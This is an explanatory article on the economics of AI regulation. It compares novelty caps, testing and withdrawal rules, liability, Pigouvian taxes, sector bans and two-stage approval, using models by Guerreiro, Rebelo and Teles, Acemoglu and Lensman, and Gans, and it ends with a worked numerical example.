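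They then applied the rule to US data on 525 occupations, assuming an AI could do the work in each at half the cost of human labour. In every occupation, the gains from wider access far outweighed concerns about inequality, so a company that valued both profit and welfare should set its price closer to cost. A company that valued only profit and stable wages should charge more than the most profitable price in the short run, while workers adjust. One that valued welfare and stability equally should start near the most profitable price and later move closer to cost.

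Caring about people usually leads Lehr and Restrepo's company to sell more, whereas a higher w in the model of testing and withdrawal leads a developer to sell less. This is mainly because Lehr and Restrepo deliberately leave out existential risks and any social risks that people could discover through testing or experience, so their company never has to decide whether to withdraw a harmful product. Monopoly also has different effects in the two models. Lehr and Restrepo's seller raises its price by holding back supply, so too few people benefit. The developer in the 2023 model captures each household's full benefit and still sells to everyone, so its good intentions could not widen access.

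Their paper therefore does not show that companies with social motives would close the testing and release gaps, but it does show that a "socially minded" company need not have w = 1. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the company, on average, values a dollar of household income at less than a dollar of its own profit. If it valued the household's dollar at fifty cents and treated harm to others the same way, it would keep selling until the known harm was about twice what the planner would accept.

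## When a ban forbids too much

A ban can leave harmful decisions to the developer and still forbid projects that society would want. This happens when someone can test a product and withdraw it, because the worst outcomes of a risky project then need not reach the public.

### The value of being able to stop

In the earlier example of a country with 99 households, the planner counts the harm to 100 people. Suppose a modest project has a benefit of u = 10, and its harm to each person is equally likely to turn out to be 0 or 1. A bolder project has a benefit of 20, and its harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If released untested, the modest project would be worth 10 − 50 = −40 on average and the bolder one 20 − 200 = −180, so the planner would refuse both.

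Now suppose the planner can test each product on a tiny group and drop it if it proves harmful. Leaving aside development costs and the short delay, the modest project is worth 5 on average, because it brings 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The bolder project is worth 10. Its bad outcome is four times as harmful, but this no longer matters because the planner would not release the product in that case.

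Economists call the gain from being free to decide later, with better information, option value. In the two-period model, an algorithm that the planner tests first has an expected social value of

βE[max(u(ℓ) − (N+1)ϕ(ℓ)², 0)]N² − f(ℓ).

The "max" replaces every loss with zero, so more novelty raises the benefit when the test goes well without adding to the loss when it goes badly. The planner still has reasons to limit novelty, because development costs rise and a more novel algorithm may fail its test more often. But the average harm σ², which discouraged novelty when release was final, no longer enters the planner's calculation. A planner that is careful about testing and withdrawal can therefore be less careful about novelty, and may want more of it than the unregulated developer does. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this result as surprising.

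### The project above the cap

An appendix to the 2023 version gives a numerical example. The algorithm is harmless with probability α, and otherwise does harm that rises with the fourth power of novelty. The developer chooses a novelty of 0.6 and releases the product to everyone at once. A planner that had to release without a test would choose 0.16, so the cap for irreversible release would be set there. A planner that can test chooses 10.7, so a cap at 0.16 would forbid the best project.

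According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer would also choose a novelty level of 10.7 if it had to test, because at that level both it and the planner would sell the product only if it were harmless. It prefers 0.6 because testing would cost it the first period's profits.

Readers cannot recompute the economists' three figures because the appendix omits the values of N and α and misprints the formula for σ². In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues correct the formula and set α at 0.1, but they also halve the benefit and still omit N. With α = 0.1, the N that makes 10.7 the best level for a tested product also makes the planner prefer to release a much less novel product immediately. The printed values therefore do not support the ranking.

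The effect does occur with other parameter values. For example, if the benefit is √ℓ, N is 55 and the algorithm has a 33% chance of being harmless, with everything else as in the appendix, the developer in the 2023 model chooses a novelty of 0.62. The planner chooses 0.20 without a test and 10.7 with one. Testing the most novel project is worth 1,713 to society on average, compared with 1,169 for releasing the least novel one at once, even though two in three tests end in withdrawal.

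A limit on expected harm would forbid the same project, because its expected harm before testing is about nine million times that of the project at 0.20. Yet the planner would do almost no harm with it, because the planner would sell the product only if it was harmless. The project at 0.20 goes to everyone untested, and its expected harm offsets an eighth of its benefit.

Lifting the cap would not give society the better project, however, because the developer would go back to 0.62 and release it untested, which in this example does far more harm than good. As long as nothing else makes the developer test, the strict cap is the better choice, even though society loses that project. The example is an argument against relying on a cap when a regulator could require tests instead.

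It also depends on a tiny test being enough. If the test had to reach just 0.11% of the population, its expected harm would cancel the advantage over the project at 0.20.

### Waiting for the danger to appear

Option value can also favour a ban. A society that holds off on a technology can still adopt it later, but may be unable to stop using it once it depends on it. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools. Once schools have adopted them, it may be impossible to go back, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

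In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. With probability p, the new technology has a hidden danger, which a disaster reveals at a random time, at a rate of λ per year. Sectors using the new technology then suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. They would all like to return to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being stuck with the new one.

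Each year without a disaster lowers p, the probability that a hidden danger exists, and lowers it equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In the paper's numerical example, p starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and a danger that exists takes twenty years on average to appear. The probability then falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and to 3% after forty.

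A sector should switch once its extra output today exceeds pλη times the lasting loss it would suffer if it got stuck. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and adoption should start slowly and speed up as p falls. If half of all sectors get stuck and yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector when the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because the technology's potential damage grows with its capabilities. The result reverses when Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage fixed.

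Private firms switch to AI too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so a sector that does great harm to democracy could be among the first to adopt it.

### Taxes and temporary bans by sector

A tax on use can correct this if every sector has its own rate. The right rate is

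τ = pλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g),

where Q is the output of the new technology, g its growth rate and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. The damage to society is δ times output, and the firm already counts γ times output. The tax is the expected value of the damage that the firm ignores. Once the firm has to pay it, the firm weighs the same gains and losses as the planner and switches at the same moment.

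Suppose firms ignore yearly damage equal to their sector's output. With growth of 2.6%, the formula gives an initial tax of 36% of output. With growth of 3.8%, it gives 250%, which no firm would pay, so the tax works as a ban. That rate falls to 41% after forty years without a disaster. So the best tax on a dangerous sector may begin as a ban and gradually become a charge that firms can afford.

Like separate limits on harm, these rates require estimates for every sector. They also require firms to agree with the government about p, as the model assumes. A single rate achieves the optimum only if the sectors that do the most damage to society are also those where firms bear the most damage themselves. Any single rate delays adoption without changing its order, because the firms with the least to lose still adopt first.

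A partial ban can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman study a ban that lets sectors below some level of social damage choose freely whether to use the technology, and forbids its use in the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a small supervised trial. They prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation whenever every firm ignores some of the damage and sectors differ only in the damage they do.

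The proof starts from the moment when the first firm in a dangerous sector wants to switch to the new technology. The firm's gains only just cover its own expected losses, so society loses from the switch once the harm to others is counted. Making the sector wait a little longer therefore helps, but a permanent ban would go too far, because p keeps falling and the technology keeps improving until even the most dangerous sector should use it. The best date to lift the ban balances the harm from sectors that would otherwise start too early against the loss from sectors held back too long. Adding a single tax rate to the ban generally improves on either policy alone, since the tax can also spread out adoption among the sectors that are free to choose.

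Unlike a cap on novelty, this ban restricts use but not development. In the model, the new technology keeps improving even while nobody uses it, so a temporary ban reduces output but doesn't slow progress. That assumption would make the ban look too favorable for a product that companies improve by watching their customers.

The length of the ban also has to fit the speed of learning. In 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety protocols. The case for such a short pause depends on that work, because at the rate of learning in the example, six quiet months would lower p only from 20% to 19.6%.

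### Learning that needs users

All of this assumes that society can learn about the danger without using the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, drops that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He compares what he calls lab learning, where evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses AI, with learning by doing, where it comes only from use.

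His model has two periods. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability p that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so the planner learns nothing without some adoption.

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. A planner that could not learn from using AI would adopt it only if p was below 25%. Now suppose that p is 35% and the planner can learn from use and stop if AI proves harmful. Adopting in the first period has an expected loss of 0.4. But there is a 65% chance that AI proves harmless and the planner can use it safely in the second period. This chance adds an expected gain of 0.585, so adopting is worthwhile overall.

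A first-period ban would avoid the loss of 0.4, but it would also prevent the learning that could lead the planner to lift it. The planner would begin the second period with p still at 35% and would refuse again, so the temporary ban would in effect become permanent.

More generally, with a weight of s on the second period, the planner adopts if p is below

(1 + s)b/(d + sb),

which is about 39% here. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs imply a plus.)

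If nobody can reverse adoption, the planner has to be more careful, because it still learns from use but any part of the economy that has adopted a harmful AI cannot drop it. With the same numbers, Gans's payoffs imply full adoption at once only if p is below about 15%, partial adoption up to about 29%, and no adoption above that. When p is 20%, the planner starts with 69% of the economy, although without learning it would have chosen full adoption. When p is 26%, it starts with 47%, although it would have allowed none if it could not learn.

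Gans summarises in a table how learning affects first-period adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI in that world, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| Without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

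Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay applies to the bottom right cell, where waiting provides information and adoption may cause permanent damage. The case against a ban is strongest in the top left cell.

### When delay is worth its cost

A regulator can learn about some harms before a product is in use, but not others. Gans thinks that laboratory evidence is most reliable when a product behaves the same inside and outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. AI that interacts with people is harder to judge because people change their behaviour in response. A trial might show that a chatbot makes school tests harder to mark and discourages students, but miss the personal tutoring that would help them later, so a regulator would delay a useful product. If a harm appears only at scale, a trial would miss it and the regulator would allow a harmful product.

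Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society can learn about a technology's risks without using it. They think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. But they accept that early adoption may help society learn, or may add to the risk. They suggest that trying a technology in a few sectors first could make sense, which a ban covering every sector would prevent.

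Beta testing falls between the two kinds of learning because it needs users, but possibly very few. A regulator who forbids wide release loses little information if a thousand people are enough to reveal a harm, but stops nearly all learning if revealing it takes the whole population.

Reversibility matters because learning about a harm is of little use to a society that cannot act on it. A company can withdraw an advertising tool in an afternoon, but schools that have rebuilt their teaching around AI may need years to change back. As society learns from a product's use, the product can also become harder to withdraw because other businesses come to depend on it. This favours small early trials over both a long ban and a quick general release. Learning through use has no value when nobody could survive or repair the harm.

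A plain ban can be the best policy even when people can learn an algorithm's effects only by using it and can easily withdraw it, because the trial itself may do too much damage. In an online appendix to the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues consider harms that small tests almost never reveal. The planner then either tests the algorithm on as many people as certainty requires or does not test it at all. It runs the large test only if the expected gain to the whole population from knowing the result is at least as large as the expected damage to society from running it. Otherwise, the best policy is to forbid both the test and the release.

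Governments can make such trials less harmful, for example by investing in cybersecurity or in ways to detect false information. Gans points out that this also makes a trial's result less valuable, since there is less damage left to avoid. When society learns through use and can reverse adoption, this drop in value reduces the extra adoption that is worth having for the sake of learning.

Withdrawal is also less disruptive if there is an alternative. Gans worries that AI companies concentrate on a few designs, so that by the time a harm appears, no good alternative exists. He compares this with nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors. A cap on novelty could make this worse by keeping every developer close to existing designs. If those designs turn out to share a flaw, the cap will have prevented work on the alternatives. Public funding for unusual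 designs would help only if the cap exempted research that stays in the laboratory.

A regulator often won't know in advance how fast a company will learn about a harm. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Koh and Sanguanmoo study this problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that limiting how widely a company may deploy its product, and adjusting the limit over time, works well across many possible ways of learning. The limit can start almost as strict as a ban and still allow enough users to produce the evidence for relaxing it.

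## What must be added to a ban

A cap on novelty controls what developers build. To get testing and withdrawal right as well, a regulator can either make those decisions itself or make developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to decide correctly. Guerreiro and colleagues have studied both kinds of rules, and the table shows how they perform if a test reveals the external harm exactly and the developer agrees with society about the risks. None of these rules includes a separate ban on development.

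| Rule | Novelty | Testing | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | Usually too high | Correct | Correct |
| Approval only at ℓ* | Correct if developers believe the threat | Correct | Correct |
| Full liability | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Limited liability | Wrong | Too little | Correct |
| Limited liability with compulsory testing | Correct if a test is worthwhile | Correct if a test is worthwhile | Correct |

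### Conditional approval

Under conditional approval, the regulator decides whether the developer must test its product or may release it immediately. It then permits sales in the second period only if the known harm, ϕ², is at most u/(N+1). The planner would set the same limits, so the rule closes both the testing gap and the release gap.

But the developer still chooses the design, and according to Proposition 6 of the 2023 version, it will aim for too much novelty. Suppose again that there are 99 households, so the planner counts the harm to 100 people. A company can build a modest chatbot with a benefit of 10 or a bolder one with a benefit of 11. Half the time, either chatbot turns out to cause each person a harm of 1, and the regulator refuses it. The other half of the time, the modest one causes each person a harm of 0.05 and the bolder one 0.1. The regulator then approves either chatbot,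 because the total harm of 5 or 10 is smaller than the benefit.

Ignoring development costs and the short delay, the modest chatbot is worth (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 to society on average, and the bolder one is worth (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5. But the company counts only its own share of the harm, so it expects to gain 4.975 from the modest chatbot and 5.45 from the bolder one. So it builds the bolder one, and society loses four-fifths of the possible gain, even though the regulator judges the finished product correctly.

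To prove the general result, Guerreiro and colleagues use ς²(ℓ), the average harm that remains once the regulator has refused the worst products. In the example, it is 0.025 for the modest chatbot and 0.05 for the bolder one. The developer ignores nearly all of this harm. If ς² rises with novelty, the developer chooses too much novelty for the same reason as when release is final.

That condition may not hold, because a more novel product may also fail its test more often. In the earlier example with 55 households, the most novel project would go on sale only if it was harmless, so conditional approval would be enough by itself. The rule does worse with products whose harm is likely to fall just below the limit.

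In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues compare conditional approval with drug regulation, where a company must test a drug and the regulator approves it only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. The regulator can keep a bad drug off the market but cannot make the company develop a better one.

### Why a ban depends on commitment

A regulator could add the earlier threat to refuse every algorithm whose novelty differs from ℓ*, the planner's choice when testing is possible, and apply the planner's testing and release limits to algorithms at ℓ*. This level may be far above the right cap for irreversible release. The rule achieves the social optimum if the developer believes the regulator will enforce it.

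The rule bars designs below ℓ* as well as those above it. A ceiling alone might not be enough, because the regulator would let some of the less novel designs go on sale untested. A developer might choose one to start earning sooner, even if the planner preferred a more novel design and a test.

The chatbot example shows why the rule is time-inconsistent. Suppose ℓ* is the novelty of the modest chatbot, and the company builds the bolder one anyway. Refusing the bolder chatbot would bring society no gain, while testing it and approving it if the result is good would bring an average gain of 0.5. If the company expects the regulator to test the chatbot rather than refuse it, the strict rule works no better than conditional approval.

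A government enforcing a ban on development faces the same temptation. If inspectors find a forbidden project at the planning stage, stopping it wastes little, and the company can build something legal. Each month of work makes stopping more wasteful, because the remaining cost of finishing the product falls. A company that expects the government to spare nearly finished projects therefore has a reason to hide its work and hurry. The ban will hold only if companies believe the government will enforce it even against an algorithm that people would by then be glad to have.

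A fine may be a more credible threat than a refusal. Refusing a useful algorithm wastes it, but a fine only transfers money, which is no loss to society in this model. The regulator could approve the bolder chatbot after a good test and still fine the company for building it. The company expected to gain only 0.475 by choosing the bolder design, so any larger fine would have deterred it. The fine would have to be the same whether or not the company sold the chatbot, or it would distort that decision too. The regulator would still need to measure novelty.

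### Making developers pay for all the harm

Liability removes the need to measure novelty. Under full liability, the developer pays for the harm to all N households, Nϕ²µ², at the end of each period. It also bears its own share, ϕ²µ², so its total cost is (N+1)ϕ²µ², the same as the planner's. Its payoff then equals social value apart from a constant, so it makes the same choices as the planner about novelty, testing and withdrawal (Proposition 7 of the 2023 version). If the bar owner had to pay all twenty neighbours for their lost sleep, she would likewise choose the right volume, test her new sound system when a test was worthwhile and unplug it when the noise did more harm than good.

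The regulator doesn't have to know ℓ*, the product's benefits or what it cost to develop. It only has to measure the harm after it occurs and collect the payment. Collecting a payment wastes nothing, so the regulator has no reason to back down later, whereas it would under a strict approval rule. In the chatbot example, the company would expect to gain 2.5 from the modest design and 0.5 from the bolder one, so it would build the modest one even without a ban.

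But the payments can be much larger than the developer's earnings. If an algorithm has a benefit of 10 and does a harm of 1 to each of 99 households, the developer earns 10 and owes 99. Few companies could pay that, and one that expects to go bankrupt has little reason to care how much it owes beyond what it can pay.

### When developers can pay only part of it

Guerreiro and colleagues model limited liability by assuming that the developer never pays more than its revenue in the same period. With p as the price of a licence, the payment is

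min{Nϕ²µ², pµ},

the smaller of the harm to households and the revenue. (The mistaken floor in the 2023 version came from printing "max" in place of "min".)

Even with this ceiling, the developer withdraws the right products once it knows the harm exactly (Proposition 8). If the harm to households is smaller than the revenue, the developer pays for all of it and makes the same choice as the planner. If the harm is larger, the developer loses all its revenue and still bears its own share of the harm, so it withdraws the product, as the planner would. A developer that bore none of the harm itself would be indifferent between selling and withdrawing in this second case, so the result would require the extra assumption that it stops selling.

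The ceiling does more damage before anyone knows whether an algorithm is harmful. Suppose an algorithm has a benefit of 10 and a 1% chance of doing a harm of 100 to each person, so the expected harm per person is 1. Under full liability, the developer would expect to pay 99 and would test first. With the ceiling, it expects to pay only 1% of its revenue, or 0.1. After subtracting that and its own expected harm of 1, it still expects to gain 8.9, so it releases the algorithm untested.

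If the same expected harm came instead from a 95% chance of a harm of about 1.05, the developer would expect to pay 9.5 and would test. Limited liability is therefore weakest against rare disasters, which are a major reason for wanting a ban.

Compulsory testing solves this problem in the 2023 model. The developer cannot sell widely until it knows how much harm its product does, and limited liability is then enough to make it withdraw the right products. It also chooses the right level of novelty, because at the design stage it expects to pay for all the harm done by whatever it ends up selling. Proposition 9 covers this combination of testing and limited liability, and Guerreiro and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to approve the release.

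The result holds only where the planner would want a test. If a product's expected harm is so low that the planner would release it immediately, compulsory testing delays its benefits unnecessarily. For a product with a five-year life, a one-month test reduces its value, before subtracting development costs, by at most about 2%.

A regulator might try to avoid even this cost by exempting low-risk products from the test. According to the January 2024 version, this does not achieve the optimum either, because when the best policy is immediate release, the developer knows that its payments will not cover the worst outcomes and so chooses the wrong level of novelty. As long as the uncovered harm grows with novelty, a cap on the novelty of untested products would keep the developer from designing one that is too risky but still qualifies for the exemption.

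Limited liability also no longer guarantees the right decision on withdrawal in the second period if a test leaves some doubt, as Guerreiro and colleagues show in the September 2024 version. Suppose that after its test, a product with a benefit of 10 still has a 5% chance of doing a harm of 10 to each of 100 people, and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm is 50, so the planner withdraws the product. The developer expects to lose only 0.5 through its own share of the harm and 0.5 in payments, so it keeps selling.

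### Charging for harm in advance

A government can instead tax the expected harm before the developer starts selling. Economists call this an ex ante Pigouvian tax, and a charge for actual harm an ex post one. For the algorithm with a 1% chance of disaster, the ex ante tax would be 99. Even if the developer's payment is capped at its revenue of 10, it would lose all of that revenue whether or not the disaster happened, so it has no reason to release the algorithm without a test.

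Compulsory insurance works similarly, because the insurer charges for the risk beforehand. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues list it among the measures that help when companies cannot pay for large damages. They also mention that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies, so requiring insurance might amount to a ban in some markets.

The September 2024 version concludes that ex ante taxes achieve the optimum despite limited liability, but this depends on tests being tiny. In the 2026 version, where larger tests are more likely to reveal something, the developer tests on too many people. The tax takes all the revenue from the test, so an extra test user lowers the developer's payoff only by its own share of the harm. In the example with 99 households, a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 1, each extra user lowers the developer's payoff by 1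 and society's by 90. A limit on test size would still be necessary.

### Developers with hidden beliefs

The analysis so far assumes that the developer and society agree about the risks. A developer that is more optimistic than society reacts too little to liability because it doesn't expect to pay much. If it is certain that its product is harmless, no amount of liability will make it test.

Liability may still remove most of the problem. Suppose a developer expects a tenth of the harm that society expects, again with 99 households and a benefit of 10. Without liability, it releases the product untested as long as society's estimate of the harm to each person is at most 100. Full liability lowers that limit to 1. The planner's limit is 0.1, so liability reduces the gap between the two limits from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10.

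A regulator could charge more than the actual damage to make up for the optimism, but it would have to know how optimistic the developer is. An ex ante tax can use society's estimate of the harm to households, which helps. But the developer also underestimates its own share of the harm, and the tax has to correct for that. In the 2026 version, the right tax for the second period is

[NEₛ + χ(Eₛ − E_d)]µ₂,

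where Eₛ is the external harm per person that society expects, E_d is what the developer expects, and χ is the developer's own exposure. The second term is larger for a more optimistic developer, which is why developers gain by pretending to be pessimistic.

The second term is tiny in a large country, though. It is at most χ/N of the first, and it disappears if the developer bears none of the harm. Under a tax that ignored it, developers would still make almost every release decision correctly in the second period. The first period is harder because the tax also has to correct for the oversized tests that optimistic developers run. That correction again depends on beliefs that the developer can misreport.

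Guerreiro and colleagues also work out the best tax per licence when the regulator cannot observe these beliefs. In the second period, the regulator charges nothing if the product does more good than harm and takes the entire price if it does more harm, so every developer makes the right decision about withdrawal. Developers also release products with low expected harm immediately, as they should. Only the size of the test is still wrong, because no single tax rate suits every possible belief. The economists' claim that Pigouvian taxes fail refers to this error, which remains even under the best such tax.

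That failure depends on the tax being proportional to the number of licences. An appendix describes a tax that achieves the optimum by taking the developer's revenue unless it sells to the right number of people. Such a tax is close to a legal limit on users, because the regulator has to work out the right number either way.

### Approval in two stages

Since March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues have recommended a policy that sets the limit directly. In the first stage, the regulator lets the developer release the product to everyone if society's estimate of the harm is within the planner's limit. Otherwise, the regulator requires a test and caps the number of users at the planner's best test size. In the second stage, the regulator uses the results to approve the product for everyone or order its withdrawal.

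The regulator can control the number of users without knowing what the developer believes. In the model, developers are never more worried about the harm than society is, and they bear only a small part of it, so they always want at least as many users as the regulator allows. They therefore sell right up to the limit, just as they build right up to a novelty cap. Even an unusually pessimistic developer would rarely cause trouble, because it would withdraw an approved product only if it expected more than N times as much external harm as society does.

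Two-stage approval also has no commitment problem. The regulator does what is best for society at each stage, so it is never tempted to break its own rule. Limited liability does not matter either, because the policy does not rely on payments. The policy still works when users overlook harm to themselves, but the regulator then has to estimate that harm too and subtract it from the product's benefit. Liability would also have to cover this harm. Otherwise, the developer could keep its revenue from customers who were left worse off by buying the product.

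Regulators have run similar schemes in other industries. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a regulatory sandbox in 2015, in which companies try new financial products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators now run sandboxes. American and German authorities have pilot programmes for self-driving cars. These schemes are evidence that regulators can supervise small trials, but they don't show that such trials reveal every harm.

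The regulator also has to know how quickly tests become more informative as they get larger. A bad first guess does less harm under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable limits than under a single test size fixed at the start, but adjustable limits require continuing supervision.

The algorithm already exists in the 2025 and 2026 models, so their result covers testing and release but not what companies should develop. Proposition 3 in these versions still lists innovation among the decisions that liability corrects, although the developer no longer makes that decision. If the company in the chatbot example could still choose its design, it would build the bolder chatbot under two-stage approval too. A development ban can correct that choice, so it complements approval, but neither is enough alone.

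### Limits, taxes and the direction of research

Two-stage approval and a novelty cap limit quantities, whereas liability and taxes put a price on harm. Weitzman's comparison of price and quantity controls does not apply directly to the 2025 and 2026 models, because the hidden information in those models is the developer's beliefs about harm rather than its costs.

His reasoning does help explain why a limit suits tests so well. Suppose the tax is slightly wrong, so that the developer's ratio of expected benefits to costs, Λ, is 10% too high. If α is 0.5, the test is 21% too large. If α is 0.9, meaning that small tests rarely reveal anything, the test is about 2.6 times as large as it should be, unless it reaches the maximum first. A limit on the number of users directly prevents the test from growing too large.

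Taxes look better when researchers can choose between technologies. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, studies two competing technologies, A and B, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Scientists decide which one to improve, and firms decide which one to use. Suppose A is already on the market with a benefit of 2 and turns out to cause a harm of 3. It should not be used in its current form, but one more successful research step would raise its benefit to 4 and make it worth using despite the harm.

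In this situation, a ban on further research into A is the worst policy that Gans compares. Firms keep using the existing version, which does more harm than good, and nobody is allowed to improve it. A ban on using A is better because it removes the harmful version, but it leaves scientists no reason to work on a better one. A tax of 3 drives the existing version off the market and still rewards anyone who makes A good enough to be worth its harm. Gans proves that such a tax is always at least as good as a ban on use.

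The ban on use also brings back the commitment problem. If someone did improve A, the government would want to lift the ban, and scientists who expected this might continue the research. Gans notes this possibility but assumes that the government keeps its word.

A tax on A alone can push too much research towards B, whose dangers nobody has ruled out. Taxing each technology according to its expected harm avoids this. Gans shows that such taxes achieve the optimum in the second period of his model if the chance of a research success follows a particular formula. He finds that if a government will act only on proven harm, liability often does better than restrictions imposed in advance, because liability makes firms that use B consider that it may also prove harmful.

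These results are weaker evidence against a novelty cap than they may seem. In Gans's main model, improving a technology adds benefits without adding harm, whereas in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model, more novelty brings more expected harm. The research ban he models also comes after a harmful product is in use, while a cap is meant to prevent the product from existing. The results are evidence against forbidding work on a better version of a harmful product while leaving the old one on sale. Gans also assumes that everyone agrees about the risks, so his model does not test whether the tax works when developers hide their optimism.

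### Using approval and liability together

Liability works only if someone can show who caused the harm. In the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad and Thomas Ulen on liability and safety regulation to support this. When damage is hard to measure or to link to a particular developer, liability deters less, and precautions before release become more valuable. The paper also cites economist Jean Tirole's related argument that limits on what companies can pay may justify rules that go beyond liability for past harm.

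If courts can make a developer pay for only part of the harm it causes others, the developer behaves like the one discussed earlier, which gives that harm less than its full weight. For example, many things influence an election, so a court might be able to attribute only 1% of the damage to one company's chatbot. The court could multiply the damages by 100 to compensate, but the company would then reach its liability ceiling much sooner.

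Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles conclude that making developers liable for actual harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides roughly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. They prefer testing and approval when disagreement is large and hidden, or when developers can avoid paying for part of the harm. A government can combine the two, using approval to control testing and release, and liability to give developers a reason to choose a better design from the start.

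In the chatbot example, suppose the regulator uses conditional approval and also makes the company pay for any harm its approved product does. The company agrees with society that each design has a 50% chance of failing the test, but it expects an approved chatbot to do less harm than society expects. It will still build the modest design if it expects more than a fifth of the harm society expects. A company that expects less than that will build the bolder design, and preventing this requires a limit on novelty that the company believes the government will enforce.

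## A worked example: what each policy recovers

A policy that misses the social optimum may still come close to it. How close depends on the size and likelihood of harms that nobody has measured for AI. Rebelo said in Kellogg Insight that the social effects of any particular algorithm are too uncertain to anticipate in realistic detail. The example below therefore uses invented numbers in the 2023 model to illustrate how the policies compare, and its results are not estimates for any real product.

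### The product

A country has nine households and one company, so the planner counts the harm to ten people. An algorithm of novelty ℓ has a benefit of u = 2√ℓ, the same curve that Guerreiro and colleagues use in their 2023 appendix. The algorithm has a 90% chance of being harmless. Otherwise, its harm to each person, ϕ², is 0.2ℓ², so the expected harm per person, σ², is 0.02ℓ². Development costs 4.05ℓ², and the two periods have equal weight (β = 0.5). Welfare leaves out the households' fixed income, and its units are arbitrary.

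The model multiplies benefits and harms by N², which is 81 here. The development cost is 81 × 0.05ℓ², so it is easiest to divide everything by 81 and multiply back at the end. If the company sells in both periods whatever the harm turns out to be, its payoff divided by 81 is

2√ℓ − 0.02ℓ² − 0.05ℓ² = 2√ℓ − 0.07ℓ².

Society counts ten times as much harm, so its payoff is

2√ℓ − 0.2ℓ² − 0.05ℓ² = 2√ℓ − 0.25ℓ².

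Now suppose a harmful product leaves the market after the first period. Society loses a tenth of the second period's expected benefit but avoids all of that period's harm. The company's payoff becomes 1.9√ℓ − 0.06ℓ², and society's becomes 1.9√ℓ − 0.15ℓ².

All four formulas have the form a√ℓ − bℓ², which is highest where ℓ^1.5 = a/(4b). That rule gives most of the novelty levels below.

The company would voluntarily withdraw a harmful product only if its novelty was above 4.64, but the planner would withdraw one at any novelty above 1. They agree about testing, because both would immediately release any algorithm with a novelty of up to 4.64. In this example, then, the company is wrong only about how novel to make the product and whether to withdraw it.

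### Bans without a release rule

Without regulation, the company chooses the novelty at which ℓ^1.5 = 2/0.28 = 7.14, so ℓ is 3.71. It gains 234.0, but the nine households together lose 200.6. Social welfare is therefore only 33.4.

A ban on algorithms with negative expected social value doesn't help, because the company would stop at a novelty of 3.71 even without it. If the company keeps selling whatever happens, the ban only rules out novelty above 4, the point where 2√ℓ = 0.25ℓ² and expected social value reaches zero.

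If the company never withdraws its product, the best cap on novelty is 1.59, where ℓ^1.5 = 2/1 = 2. The company builds up to the cap, and welfare rises to 1.89 × 81 = 153.1. The company's payoff falls by 44.2, but households' losses fall by 163.8. The cap works well because reducing novelty from 3.71 to 1.59 cuts the harm of a bad outcome by 82% and the benefit by only 35%.

The regulator doesn't need to find this level exactly. A cap that is 20% too high reduces welfare by only 3.0, and any cap between about 0.04 and 3.71 is better than no cap. Very low caps do unusually well in this example because, with a benefit of 2√ℓ, even a little novelty is worth a lot.

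### The bad outcome at 2.16

A planner who can withdraw a harmful product prefers a more novel design. The payoff from a design with novelty ℓ is 1.9√ℓ − 0.15ℓ², which is highest when ℓ^1.5 = 1.9/0.6 = 3.17, or ℓ = 2.16. Welfare is then 169.5, the highest possible.

Suppose a regulator sets the cap at 2.16 but lets the company decide about withdrawal. One time in ten, the product turns out to be harmful. The harm to each person is then 0.93 and the benefit is 2.94, so the company keeps selling. But the harm to all ten people is 9.3, more than three times the benefit, so the planner would withdraw the product.

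The social loss from staying on sale in the bad outcome is (9.30 − 2.94) × 81 = 515.4 before weighting. The second period has half weight and the bad outcome has a 10% chance, so the expected loss is 25.8, which reduces welfare from 169.5 to 143.7. This is lower than welfare under the stricter cap of 1.59, even though 2.16 is the planner's own choice of novelty.

### Adding approval or liability

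With conditional approval and no cap, the regulator removes a harmful product after the first period. The company maximises 1.9√ℓ − 0.06ℓ² and chooses a novelty of 3.97, which is higher than with no regulation. Approval reduces its expected revenue by only 5% but halves the company's own expected harm, so more novel designs become more attractive. Welfare still rises to 115.0 because society avoids the second period's harm.

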